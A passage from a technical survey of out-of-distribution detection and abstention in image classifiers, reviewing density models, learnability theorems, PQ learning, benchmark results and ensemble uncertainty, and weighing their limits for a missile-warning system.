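Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies in the training data and which features vary together. If the features are uncorrelated, the distance is the number of standard deviations between the image and the class average in each feature, combined by Pythagoras' theorem. An image that is 3 standard deviations from the average in one feature and 4 in another has a distance of 5.

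Mahalanobis distance works best if each class forms a single cluster around its average. A nearest-neighbour detector doesn't need this assumption. It measures the distance from z to the k-th closest training image, with k perhaps 10 or 50. Both methods give the same score to any two images with the same features, so they can't detect differences that the network discarded when computing those features.

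A density model is a separate network trained only on familiar images. It estimates p(x), the probability or density of an image x among those images, and the detector flags x if log p(x) is low. Hybrid detectors combine outputs with features.

### Why density models fail

Density models can fail to detect unfamiliar images, even though they directly estimate how common an image is. A model trained on photographs of clothing assigns higher probability to handwritten digits than to clothing, and one trained on animals and vehicles does the same with house numbers. On these pairs, flagging the least probable images as unfamiliar does worse than guessing.

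*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) suggests that the fault may lie in the detection rule rather than the model. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the most probable single sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, yet nobody will ever see it, because nearly every real sequence has about 750 heads. Images of house numbers might be like the all-heads sequence, individually probable but never encountered. If so, a detector should flag images with unusually high probability as well as those with low probability.

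Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, find this implausible because it implies that house numbers belong among the possible pictures of animals and vehicles. If the two sources overlap, no detector can separate them perfectly, and a more accurate model might not improve detection. In one experiment, they drew the familiar images from a trained density model, so that they knew the exact probabilities, and used celebrity faces as the unfamiliar images. The exact probabilities gave an AUROC of 0.96, while a second, half-trained model reached 0.98.

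Zhang and colleagues instead blame errors in the models, and show that these errors can be very small. Suppose there are a million familiar images, all equally likely, and 100 unfamiliar ones that never occur. A perfect model gives each familiar image a probability of one in a million and each unfamiliar image zero. Now suppose the model wrongly assigns a ten-thousandth of the total probability to the unfamiliar images, split equally. Each unfamiliar image then gets 0.0001/100, or one in a million, and each familiar image gets slightly less. A detector that uses these probabilities to judge familiarity will rank every unfamiliar image as more familiar than every familiar one. On fresh familiar images, the average log-probability falls only from −13.8155 to −13.8156, so an ordinary test of the model would not reveal the problem.

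This can happen when there are far fewer possible unfamiliar images than familiar ones. Smooth images are an example because many more pixel combinations produce a texture than a smooth surface. A uniform grey frame from a failed sensor would be an extreme case. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* adds that the density models it examines misplace probability because they learn correlations between neighbouring pixels that are not specific to the training images.

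### Why no score catches everything

Even a perfect density model could not catch every kind of unfamiliar input. Zhang and colleagues prove that any detector that scores one input at a time does no better than chance on at least one unfamiliar source. They assume only that different inputs can share a score.

The proof constructs such a source by taking all the familiar inputs that share a given score, moving their probability onto just a few of them, and repeating this for many scores. The new source produces a very different mix of inputs, but the scores have exactly the same distribution as before, so a threshold that flags 5% of familiar inputs also flags 5% of the new ones. In their example, familiar points form a round cloud and the score depends only on distance from the centre. If every point slides around to a single diagonal line while keeping its distance from the centre, no score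 changes. The two cancelling scores described by Magesh and colleagues are another case of this construction.

The remedy is to specify in advance which unfamiliar inputs matter. A likelihood-ratio detector divides an input's probability under a model of familiar images by its probability under a second model that represents unfamiliar ones. If the second model is correct, no test does better. Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, defend the ratio as a principled method, not just a patch for failing density models. Researchers have built the second model from distorted training images, a general image collection and an image compressor. In missile warning, it would have to represent weapons that an adversary is hiding, and a wrong guess about them would make the detector better at detecting the imagined missiles but worse at detecting the real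 ones.

### When familiar data are enough

*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) examines what a system can learn from familiar data alone. The system picks a rule from a fixed family, such as all networks of a certain size, and the rule either assigns an input to a known class or flags it as unfamiliar. Detection is learnable if, as the familiar data grow, the system's error approaches that of the best rule in the family. The error must do so for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar sources under consideration, and at a rate engineers could state beforehand.

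No learner can be guaranteed to find the best rule for detecting unfamiliar inputs if familiar and unfamiliar sources may produce the same input. Suppose that a known missile and a new one can produce the same image, and that the new missile accounts for a share α of these images. Accepting the image as familiar is wrong with probability α, and flagging it is wrong with probability 1 − α. The best choice depends on α, but the training images all come from the known missile and carry no information about α. If α is 0.9, a learner that always accepts the image has an error of 90%, while flagging it would have an error of 10%. More recordings of the known missile would not reduce this difference. Fang and colleagues extend this argument to any overlap, provided that the rules available to the learner include one with practically no errors on familiar inputs and another with practically none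 on unfamiliar inputs.

Ruling out overlap does not fully solve the problem. The next theorem concerns families of rules whose VC dimension is finite. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that a family can divide into two groups in every possible way. For straight lines on a flat surface, it is three. In ordinary learning theory, a finite VC dimension helps because it means that a limited number of examples is enough, but for detection it is an obstacle. The theorem also assumes that, for any input, some rule in the family flags it, and that rules in the family can accept unlimited numbers of inputs.

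The proof uses a set of points that is larger than the VC dimension and that some rule in the family accepts in full. The family cannot divide a set this large in every possible way, so some division into familiar and unfamiliar points matches no rule. The learner's data contain only the familiar points. In service, any of the unfamiliar points could turn up, and for each one the family has a rule that flags it. To match the best rule in every case, the learner needs a single rule that accepts all the familiar points and flags all the unfamiliar ones, but the family has no such rule.

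When familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap, fully connected networks and detectors based on softmax or energy can learn to tell them apart only if the number of possible inputs is finite and the network is large enough. Digital images meet the first condition, but the number is too large for this to be useful. A 64-pixel image with 256 brightness levels has about 10¹⁵⁴ possible versions, and a theorem about unlimited data cannot be used to work out how many recordings would be enough in practice.

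The theory is more helpful for unfamiliar inputs that are far from familiar ones. If every unfamiliar input is more than some fixed distance from every familiar one, and all inputs lie within a bounded region, a nearest-neighbour detector succeeds as the training data grow. Eventually every familiar input has a close neighbour in the training data and no unfamiliar input does, so a distance threshold separates them. This separation must also hold in the features the detector uses. The result supports using a detector for striped frames and similar faults. It offers little help with a new missile whose plume resembles a known one, because near inputs may overlap with familiar ones, and Fang and colleagues leave open when near inputs can be detected. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024), an extended version of their paper, adapts the theory to the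 measures experimenters commonly use and again proves impossibility theorems.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider these results too pessimistic. They let the amount of data needed depend on the case, instead of requiring one amount to be enough for every case. Several problems that were impossible under the stricter requirement then become learnable. This helps a warning centre less, because it does not know which case it faces and so could not tell when it had collected enough data.

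### What a sample of the new inputs makes possible

Guarantees become possible if the system may abstain and also receives unlabelled examples of the new inputs before it has to classify them. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, prove this for any change in the inputs, however large. Their setting, PQ learning, has labelled examples from a familiar source P and unlabelled ones from a new source Q. The system must have few errors on Q and few abstentions on P. Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

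1. It trains a classifier on the labelled familiar inputs.
2. It searches the same family of rules for a rival that agrees with the classifier on all the familiar examples but disagrees on more than a share ε of the new ones.
3. It abstains wherever the classifier and the rival disagree.
4. It repeats the search among the inputs it still answers, and stops when it finds no such rival. This takes at most 1/ε rounds.

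Suppose each rule in the family outputs "missile launch" if a hot spot's burn time falls within a certain range. Recorded launches last 60 to 180 seconds, and recorded fires last more than 400. Many ranges fit these recordings, but only some include 300 seconds. Rejectron abstains on new hot spots that last about 300 seconds if they make up a large share of the new data, but if there are only a few, it may classify them, possibly wrongly.

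The proof that errors stay low assumes that the correct rule belongs to the family and that the right label for each input has not changed. The correct rule therefore matches all the familiar labels. If the classifier still gave wrong answers on more than ε of the new inputs, the correct rule would count as a rival, and the algorithm would not have stopped. Abstentions on familiar inputs stay rare because every rival gives the same answers as the classifier on the familiar examples.

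The unlabelled examples are essential. If engineers choose the classifier and its abstention rule in advance, an adversary who finds one input that the system accepts and misclassifies can send copies of it until nearly every answer is wrong. Rejectron can detect the copies because there are so many of them. Goldwasser and colleagues compare this to the first lung scans of COVID-19 patients, which might each have looked normal but were suspicious as a group.

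The guarantee on the abstention rate covers only inputs from the familiar source. On a new source, the rate can be as high as the familiar rate plus the total variation distance between the two sources. If the system abstains on 1% of familiar inputs and the distance is 0.3, the limit is 31%. If the sources have nothing in common, the system may abstain on every new input. Routine inputs are better protected, because the abstention rate can at most double if no kind of input is more than twice as common in the new source as in the familiar one.

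Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, give an algorithm called Slice-and-Dice that is easier to run than Rejectron. Rejectron needs a training procedure that finds the best rule even when the labels are noisy, which may take a great deal of computing. Slice-and-Dice splits the inputs by predicted class, then trains further classifiers within each class to tell new inputs from familiar ones while hardly ever flagging a familiar one. It abstains on whatever these classifiers flag. It needs only a learner that reliably avoids one kind of mistake, and Kalai and Kanade prove that PQ learning requires at least that. They also give evidence that PQ learning is harder than ordinary learning, since a fast PQ learning method for some very simple rules, which ordinary learners handle easily, would solve what was then a long-standing open problem.

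Other work tests a whole batch of inputs at once. A test in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023) finds the region where classifiers that do almost equally well on familiar data disagree, and rejects the batch if too many new inputs fall there. Early tests of this kind were allowed to reject a batch over a tiny change. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) defines a version that must accept small changes, and notes that counting any PQ learner's abstentions gives such a test. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) treats batch tests and abstention on single inputs as coarse and fine versions of one problem. Adil and Blasiok (2026), in *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift*, estimate the average of a quantity over the new inputs, which does not determine its value for any single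 input.

A missile track grows frame by frame, so work on sequences is closer to the warning problem. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, study systems that copy an expert's actions, such as driving, in a changed environment. Their system follows one policy, compares it with a small set of alternatives that also fit the training demonstrations, and stops as soon as any of them would act differently. Treating each step as a separate PQ problem would make the required number of recordings grow with the square of the number of steps, a factor of 10,000 for 100 steps. Their method avoids that growth when total penalties stay bounded, but it still needs many unlabelled recordings of the expert in the new environment.

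### Whether a warning system could meet the requirements

For gradual or routine changes, a warning system probably could collect unlabelled examples in advance. After a new batch of satellites enters service, it could record images of fires, flares and test launches for weeks before anyone relied on the classifier. With a million labelled and a million unlabelled examples, the formula of Goldwasser and colleagues limits abstentions on familiar inputs to roughly 3.5% and errors on new ones to roughly 7%. This assumes a very simple family of classifiers, with a VC dimension of 10, and allows a 1% chance that the guarantee fails. At the 10,000 hot spots a day assumed earlier, collecting the new examples would take 100 days. These are worst-case limits, and actual performance could be much better, but a modern network has a VC dimension far larger than 10, which weakens the guarantee.

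This guarantee, like one on selective risk, is an average over mostly harmless inputs, so it can hold even if the system gets an attack wrong. Ruling out an error on one input in a million requires an ε below one in a million. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the numbers of labelled and unlabelled examples must each be on the order of the VC dimension divided by ε². Here that is about ten trillion of each. At 10,000 a day, collecting the unlabelled examples would take 2.7 million years.

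The guarantee fails even for a massed attack, which would produce many unfamiliar inputs. Suppose 200 new missiles appear within ten minutes. In a sample covering the whole day they make up about 2% of the inputs, so the system could misclassify all of them without breaking even the 7% limit. In a sample covering only those ten minutes they make up about three quarters of the inputs, but with only about 270 inputs, the formula's limit on errors exceeds 100%. Lengthening the window adds data but reduces the attack's share of it. This failure may matter little for a massed attack, since officers would notice 200 sudden hot spots without an algorithm. It matters most for one missile or a handful, and hundreds of frames of a single plume do not help, because the theorem requires independent examples.

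Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that abstention can also be useful after the fact, for instance when a website reviews the day's images and removes the offensive ones. A warning centre could use a daily review to find new kinds of harmless event, or a foreign missile that is still being tested. Once analysts had labelled the tests, the missile would be a familiar input, but this would not help with a weapon that first appears in an attack.

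For any single input, the classifier in *Reliable Learning in Challenging Environments* either abstains or gives a label that is certain to be correct, as long as the correct rule belongs to the assumed family. A simple way to do this is to answer only when every rule in the family that fits the training data gives the same label. This method needs no sample of new inputs, but it may abstain on nearly all of them, because a large family usually contains two rules that fit the training data but label a new input differently. Goldwasser and colleagues cite a 1990 result showing that, for a family as simple as rectangles, avoiding all errors while rarely abstaining can take exponentially many examples, even when new inputs come from the same distribution as the training data.

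These guarantees could apply at most to detecting launches. An image of a burning rocket engine shows a launch on any day, but whether the launch is an attack can vary, which breaks the assumption that an input's label stays the same.

Engineers could give Rejectron simulated inputs instead of real ones. As with conformal risk control, the guarantee would then cover only inputs that resemble the simulated ones.

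## Benchmark experiments on how many unfamiliar inputs detectors miss

Researchers use benchmarks, usually collections of photographs, to measure how many unfamiliar inputs a real detector misses, since learning theory does not settle the question. Their results vary widely. With one strong network, the best detector misses about 1% of the images in an easy collection of plants and 65% of those in a hard collection published in September 2026.

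### How a benchmark works

A benchmark pairs a familiar dataset with images of other things. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, compared about 40 detection methods in this way:

1. They trained a classifier on a familiar dataset, such as the ten classes of CIFAR-10.
2. They took unfamiliar images from other datasets and removed those that overlapped with the familiar classes. For CIFAR-10, this meant discarding 1,203 images from one dataset and 1,305 from another.
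3. They adjusted each detector's settings on a separate group of unfamiliar images, whose classes did not appear in the final test.
4. They ran the detector on familiar and unfamiliar test images and computed AUROC and FPR@95.

The separate group in step 3 prevents the inflated results that come from adjusting detectors on the test images. Several earlier teams had done this, but an operator waiting for an unknown weapon could not. The first version of OpenOOD had a related flaw, because some of its test classes also appeared among the unfamiliar images available for training, so a method could learn to recognise them.

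The benchmark reports results for near and far images separately. For CIFAR-10, near images show other objects, such as bottles and apples, and far images show digits, textures or scenery. With ResNet-50, a widely used network, the best combination of training method and detector reached an AUROC of 0.96 on images far from ImageNet's classes but only 0.82 on near ones.

No method did best on every benchmark. Among detectors that need no retraining, nearest neighbours did best on unfamiliar images similar to CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 0.91. On images similar to ImageNet it scored 0.71, below the 0.76 of the simple softmax baseline. ASH, which alters the network's features before computing an energy score, was the best of these detectors on images very different from ImageNet (0.96) but one of the weaker ones on images very different from CIFAR-10 (0.78). A warning centre would have to choose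 its detector before it knew which kind of unfamiliar input it would face.

A detector with a higher AUROC can also miss more unfamiliar inputs. In one comparison by Rozumnyi and colleagues, a detector with an AUROC of 0.80 accepted 75% of unfamiliar images at the 95% threshold, while the energy score, with an AUROC of 0.69 on the same network and images, accepted 67%.

FPR@95 avoids this problem because it describes one threshold, but it doesn't account for how often unfamiliar inputs arrive or whether the classifier gets them wrong. Its definition also varies between studies. Zhang, Yang and colleagues count unfamiliar inputs as the positives, so their FPR@95 is the share of familiar inputs that a detector flags when it catches 95% of unfamiliar ones.

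Standard benchmarks also make familiar inputs easy to recognize, because the familiar test images closely resemble the training images. Zhang, Yang and colleagues made a harder version by adding corrupted photographs, drawings and newly collected pictures of the same classes, which a detector should accept as familiar. Every method they tried had serious trouble with this version. A missile warning system would face the same difficulty whenever a new satellite viewed a known missile from a new orbit.

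### What the scores measure

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that these failures have a common cause. Feature-based scores measure how unusual an image's features are, and output-based scores measure how unsure the network is about which known label to choose, but neither measures whether the image comes from a different source.

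In one simple demonstration, a network learned to classify photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy. It had not been trained to tell cats from dogs, so its features for the two almost entirely overlapped. When it was given photographs of dogs, Mahalanobis distance detected them with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Another small network, trained on cars and trucks, classified dogs as trucks about as confidently as it classified real trucks.

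A warning classifier might be more like these toy networks than like one trained on 1,000 classes. If it only has to separate launches from fires, glint and aircraft, its training doesn't reward learning features that distinguish a new kind of launch vehicle from an old one.

Larger networks have the same problem to a lesser degree. Li and colleagues tested four output-based scores on 14 networks trained or adapted for ImageNet, using three collections of unfamiliar images. The average FPR@95 was above 60% for every score, and 66.5% for maximum softmax probability. Individual results ranged from 31% to 86%. One group of photographs showing striped textures received the same confidence as familiar images, so all four scores performed at about chance level on it.

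High uncertainty is an equally poor sign that an input is unfamiliar. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, which makes the network's choice of label uncertain. These images are familiar by definition, but the scores separated them from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. A detector would probably confuse a faint plume from a known missile with an unfamiliar input in the same way.

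To find out how much of the error better scoring could remove, Li and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. No real detector has this advantage. Even so, the classifier could not fully separate the two groups on the harder datasets, which suggests that the networks had discarded some of the relevant information. (A more complex classifier might recover part of it, so this is an estimate of the limit and not a proof.)

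Most of the remaining error came from features that did not help detection. When Li and colleagues kept only the combinations of features that worked best for detecting a given unfamiliar dataset, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by more than ten percentage points on average. But the best combinations for one dataset made detection worse on others, so engineers could make this improvement only if they already had examples of what they wanted to detect.

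### Larger networks and training on outliers

Li and colleagues also tested the usual remedies, and larger networks with broader training did help. On ImageNet-OOD, a collection of images chosen to avoid ImageNet's 1,000 classes, a detector using the largest raw output accepted 80% of unfamiliar images with ResNet-50 and 45% with a very large network pre-trained on internet-scale data. But progress was slow, and even with the largest network, the linear classifier given examples of both groups fell more than five percentage points short of a perfect AUROC. Ordinary detectors did worse.

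Another remedy, outlier exposure, trains the network to give equal probability to every class when it receives images from a chosen set of outliers. It improved detection on most of the test datasets, though not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers used in training. However, accuracy fell by more than 10% on altered or newly collected images of familiar classes, because the network had learned to make low-confidence predictions on a wide range of images. A warning system trained this way could detect new objects better but classify known missiles worse in poor viewing conditions.

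Engineers could instead add a class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but did poorly on hamsters and mice. The extra class worked only for things similar to its examples.

Combining features with outputs helped on textures but gave no consistent benefit elsewhere. Density models did not make detection reliable either. When Li and colleagues made a statistical model of ImageNet features less accurate, its detection of unfamiliar images steadily improved.

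Their evidence is strongest against detectors that rely on one classifier's outputs. The small examples show that bad failures can occur, but not how common they are. The test of 14 networks did not include the best feature-based detectors. The September 2026 study covered many more detectors.

### A test made from labelling errors

Rozumnyi and colleagues built Fi-ImageNet-1k from mistakes in ImageNet. An earlier project had rechecked the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set and found 2,597 that its annotators could not assign to any of the 1,000 classes. Two annotators re-examined each of these images using an AI-written description, reverse image searches and pictures of similar classes, and a third joined them when they disagreed. The annotators agreed that 655 images showed an identifiable object outside all 1,000 classes. Another 962 did belong to at least one of the classes,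 and 980 remained ambiguous.

These 655 images are hard to recognise as unfamiliar because people had once labelled them as familiar. For example, they had labelled a Denison barb, a tropical fish, as an electric ray. More than half of the images show a close relative of a familiar class, such as another breed or a similar instrument. They also come from the same collection as the familiar images, so a detector cannot exploit a difference in how the photographs were gathered.

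Rozumnyi and colleagues ran 21 detectors on each of eight networks trained on ImageNet's labels. The lowest FPR@95 was 64.4%, achieved by a variant of Mahalanobis distance on a network with 6.7 billion parameters. On the oldest network, ResNet-50, the lowest was 80.2%. Because there were only 655 images, chance could shift these figures by up to about four percentage points, which is too little to change the conclusion.

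They also tested models that match images to text. Such a model can compare a photograph with the names of the 1,000 familiar classes and with a second list of names for other things. If the photograph matches the second list better, the detector flags it. The content of that list made a large difference:

| Second list of names | FPR@95, average of eight models | FPR@95, best model |
|---|---|---|
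| None (best of seven ordinary scores) | 77.8% | 71.8% |
| General dictionary, keeping names far from the familiar classes | 74.6% | 68.9% |
| About 20 close relatives of each familiar class, suggested by GPT-5.4 | 58.6% | 51.3% |
| Dictionary and close relatives combined | 58.8% | 51.2% |
| The correct names of the unfamiliar objects | 13.8% | 6.0% |

No usable combination in the study had a miss rate below 51%. The detector in the last row is not usable, because it requires someone to know in advance what will turn up. Its result does show that the best models had kept enough information to recognise most of these objects as unfamiliar, but lacked the right names to compare the objects with.

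This is encouraging for threats that analysts can describe but have never recorded. A list of plausible foreign missile designs might help in the same way, if a model could connect each description to sensor data. With a poorly chosen list, however, a detector can do much worse. The list of close relatives worked best on hard images, but on the easy plant images it gave an average FPR@95 of 40.4%, compared with 1.2% for the dictionary.

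### Why the test set matters so much

The same study includes much better results on other datasets. The table shows the best FPR@95 of the 21 detectors on EVA02-L, the most accurate of the eight classifiers. The last column covers small samples of 151 to 383 images, from which another team had removed every picture containing a familiar class.

| Unfamiliar dataset | Full dataset | Cleaned sample |
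|---|---|---|
| Plants | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| OpenImage-O, assorted photographs | 5.8% | 4.3% |
| Textures | 21.2% | 9.7% |
| SSB easy, classes less similar to ImageNet's | 30.0% | 7.3% |
| Species | 40.2% | 15.1% |
| IN1k-OOD | 48.2% | 35.7% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% | already checked |

Part of the variation comes from faulty test sets. If a supposedly unfamiliar photograph contains a familiar object, a detector is right to accept it, but the benchmark counts this as a miss. Only 151 of 400 images sampled from SSB easy remained after cleaning. Across the 11 datasets that the other team cleaned, the average FPR@95 fell from 22.6% to 12.2%. Critics who quote the higher figures therefore overstate how often good detectors miss ordinary unfamiliar images.

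Most of the remaining variation probably comes from how closely the unfamiliar images resemble familiar ones. A plant looks unlike nearly everything in ImageNet's 1,000 classes, while an unfamiliar breed of dog can look very much like a familiar one. Fi-ImageNet-1k consists entirely of images that had already fooled people, so the 64.4% figure applies to hard cases, not to a random unfamiliar photograph.

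Some of the good results, though, overstate how well detectors handle unfamiliar inputs, because the networks had already trained on similar images. EVA02-L had trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection that also supplied the images in ImageNet-OOD. Its FPR@95 on ImageNet-OOD was 18.8%, compared with 64.1% for ResNet-50, which had trained only on the 1,000 familiar classes. EVA02-L is a better network in other ways too, so prior exposure does not account for the whole difference. Li and colleagues also found that AUROC improved sharply for networks that had trained on ImageNet-21k. A detector in a warning system would not have this advantage with an adversary's secret weapon, which would be absent from its training data.

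The table also uses the best detector for each dataset, chosen after the results were known. Seven different detectors ranked first on at least one of the study's 14 other datasets. A poorly chosen detector can be useless. A version of ASH, the detector that did well on far images in OpenOOD, accepted 95.9% of the Fi-ImageNet-1k images when used with the ConvNeXt-B network. Flagging 5% of all images at random would have let through 95%.

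### Selective classification when the data change

Selective classifiers also have trouble with unfamiliar data. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) measured how far such systems fall short of perfect abstention. If a classifier is right on 90% of inputs, a perfect confidence score would let it answer that 90% with no errors. If it answered 95% of inputs (a coverage of 95%), at most 90/95 of its answers, or 94.7%, could be right. The selective classification gap is the difference between this ideal accuracy and the accuracy a system achieves at the same coverage.

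The gap between a classifier's accuracy at a given coverage (the share of inputs it answers) and the ideal has several causes, including noisy labels, a network too simple for the task, and confidence scores that rank wrong answers above right ones. Rescaling the scores, for instance with a temperature, did little to close the gap because it hardly changed their ranking. Distribution shift adds to the gap. Rabanser and Papernot trained classifiers on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested them on versions with noise, blur, fog and other corruptions. As the corruption became more severe, accuracy at a given coverage fell further below the ideal. The classifiers made more mistakes, and their confidence scores became worse at identifying them.

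They found a gap on hospital data too. Camelyon17 contains microscope images of tissue that a classifier must label as cancerous or not, and the test images come from a hospital that supplied none of the training data. The images differ between hospitals even though the classes stay the same. Switching hospitals is therefore more like switching to a new batch of satellites than adding artificial fog is.

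*Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift* (2026) reports results on images from an unseen hospital in the same collection, using models that match images to text and were not trained for this task. With the model that abstained best, a method that answered every image was right on 62.1%, while one that abstained on 17.7% was right on 65.6% of the rest. If both methods started from the same answers, perfect abstention at that rate would have raised accuracy to 75.5% (62.1/82.3), so the actual gain was only about a quarter of the possible one. Another method got 69.1% right without abstaining. These models were weak to begin with, and a classifier trained on tissue images might abstain more usefully.

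Better scores for deciding when to abstain can reduce errors. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) tested scores based on likelihood ratios, both on altered images of familiar classes and on new classes, and reports a better trade-off between coverage and errors than earlier methods. The improvement also appeared with an ordinary ResNet-50, so it did not depend on a huge pre-trained network. But a better trade-off on known test sets does not limit how many errors a system will make when its inputs shift in a new way. Rabanser and Papernot note that their measure treats all mistakes as equally bad, which limits its use for missile warning.

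### What the rates would mean in a day

If a warning classifier receives 1,000 routine events a day and its OOD detector accepts 95% of them, the system abstains on the other 50, needlessly whenever the classifier would have been right. If the detector did as well on hard unfamiliar events as the best supervised result on Fi-ImageNet-1k, it would miss about 64 of every 100.

If one hard unfamiliar event arrived each month, the detector would flag about 1,500 routine events a month and have a 36% chance of flagging the unfamiliar one. On average, people would review about 4,200 routine events for each hard unfamiliar event the detector caught.

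Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The study does not report results at other thresholds for this detector, but the detector's AUROC of 0.806 and FPR@95 of 64.4% are enough for a rough model. If strangeness scores follow a bell curve for both groups, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for familiar inputs, the two published figures imply a mean of about 1.26 and a standard deviation of about 1.06 for unfamiliar inputs. The share of unfamiliar inputs that pass at a threshold t is then Φ((t − 1.26)/1.06), where Φ(x) is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of x.

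| Familiar events accepted | Routine events flagged per day | Hard unfamiliar events that pass, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1 | 96 |
| 99% | 10 | 84 |
| 95% (measured) | 50 | 64 |
| 90% | 100 | 51 |
| 80% | 200 | 35 |
| 50% | 500 | 12 |
| 32% | about 680 | 5 |

To catch 95 of 100 hard events, the system would have to abstain on more than two thirds of its routine work. If each review took the three minutes that the American warning team has for a missile, 50 abstentions a day would take two and a half hours. About 680 would take 34 hours, more than one team could do even working around the clock. The real curve may differ from this model, especially at the extremes, but any detector with these two published figures has a similar trade-off between catching hard events and limiting abstentions on routine work.

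### The case for partial detection

A detector that catches 36 of 100 hard events is better than none, because a plain classifier would flag none of them. That benefit may justify fifty short reviews a day. The detector could also catch nearly all of the easy cases, such as frames from a broken sensor, if these are as distinctive as plants are among ImageNet's classes. Separate detectors for infrared and radar would together miss about 41% of hard events if each missed 64% and their misses were independent, but an object built to be hard to recognise might well fool both.

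How much a partial detector helps depends on what people conclude when it raises no flag. At the 95% threshold, a hard unfamiliar event is about seven times as likely to be flagged as a routine one (35.6% against 5%), so a flag is a reasonable cause for a second look. The absence of a flag is much weaker evidence. Because 64.4% of hard unfamiliar events and 95% of routine ones go unflagged, it lowers the odds that an event is unfamiliar by only about a third. Officers who took an unflagged "launch" verdict as evidence that the system had identified a known missile could become more confident than they would have been without the detector, with little justification.

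### From photographs to warning sensors

These percentages cannot be applied directly to a warning system. Photographs of everyday objects show colour, texture and shape, while a distant plume may fill only a few pixels, which could make new objects harder to distinguish. But a warning system can track how brightness and position change over time, and physics limits how a real missile can move, so some objects that resemble missiles may be easier to detect than unfamiliar objects in photographs. Internet-scale collections of photographs have also made networks better at detecting unfamiliar pictures, and there is no comparable public collection of missile launches.

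In these benchmarks, any label the classifier gives an unfamiliar object is wrong. But a warning system that fails to flag a new missile as unfamiliar could still correctly classify it as a "missile launch", so an FPR@95 of 64% does not mean that the system would miss 64% of attacks with new missiles.

Benchmarks also score each photograph separately, while sensor errors can come in clusters. A single fault may produce thousands of similar frames within minutes. If the detector accepts one, it will probably accept most of the others, and the repeated detections could look like confirmation.

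## Experiments on uncertainty estimates and disagreement between models

Disagreement between the models in an ensemble tends to grow as inputs become less familiar, but in most experiments it grows more slowly than the errors do. Models also tend to make the same mistakes, and a mistake they all share produces no disagreement.

### Noise and lack of knowledge

A classifier can be uncertain because the data are noisy. For example, a plume may be so faint that a launch and a gas flare would produce the same few bright pixels. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty, and more training examples do not reduce it. A classifier can also be uncertain because it has seen too few similar examples, as with a new missile. Recordings of the new missile would reduce this epistemic uncertainty, which is the only one of the two kinds that suggests an input is unfamiliar.

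The usual way to separate the two uses entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the classes:

H(p) = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + … + p_K log₂ p_K)

With two classes, the entropy is 0 bits if the model is certain and 1 bit if it gives each class 50%. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) takes the entropy of the models' averaged prediction as the total uncertainty and splits it into these two parts:

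total uncertainty = average entropy of the single models + disagreement

The average entropy estimates the noise. Subtracting it from the total leaves the disagreement, which estimates the lack of knowledge. The table applies the formula to four hypothetical models.

| Probability of "missile launch" from each model | Total (bits) | Noise (bits) | Disagreement (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
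| 99%, 99%, 1%, 1% | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 99%, 99%, 99%, 99% | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

The top row could come from a faint plume and the middle row from a new object on which the models disagree. The bottom row could come from a well-known missile or from a broken detector's striped frame that all four models misread in the same way. The formula cannot separate the two bottom-row cases because it uses only the models' outputs. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) makes the same point about ensembles, which never compare an input with the training data.

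Disagreement can still be more informative than one model's confidence. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) reports a hospital test in which five models trained on intensive-care patients received the records of newborns. Their disagreement detected the newborns with an AUROC of 0.752, a small improvement over the 0.701 for a score based on the highest class probability.

### Calibration, dropout and ensembles

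A well-calibrated classifier is right on 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence. To calculate a classifier's expected calibration error, engineers group its answers by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a classifier gives 600 answers with an average confidence of 95% and gets 91% of them right, and gives another 400 with an average confidence of 70% and gets 60% right. The gaps are 4 and 10 percentage points, so the expected calibration error is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 10, or 6.4 points.

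Temperature scaling is the simplest correction. Engineers choose the temperature T that gives the highest overall probability to the correct labels of held-out familiar inputs, then use the same T for all later inputs. Because T is a single number chosen on familiar data, it contains no information about unfamiliar data. Good calibration is also of little help in identifying which answers are wrong, since a classifier that gives every event a probability of attack equal to the overall attack rate is perfectly calibrated.

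Monte Carlo dropout gets several answers from one network:

1. During training, the software switches off a random share of the network's units at each step, perhaps 10%.
2. In use, engineers leave the random switching on and run each input many times, often 100.
3. They average the outputs to get a prediction and treat the spread as uncertainty.

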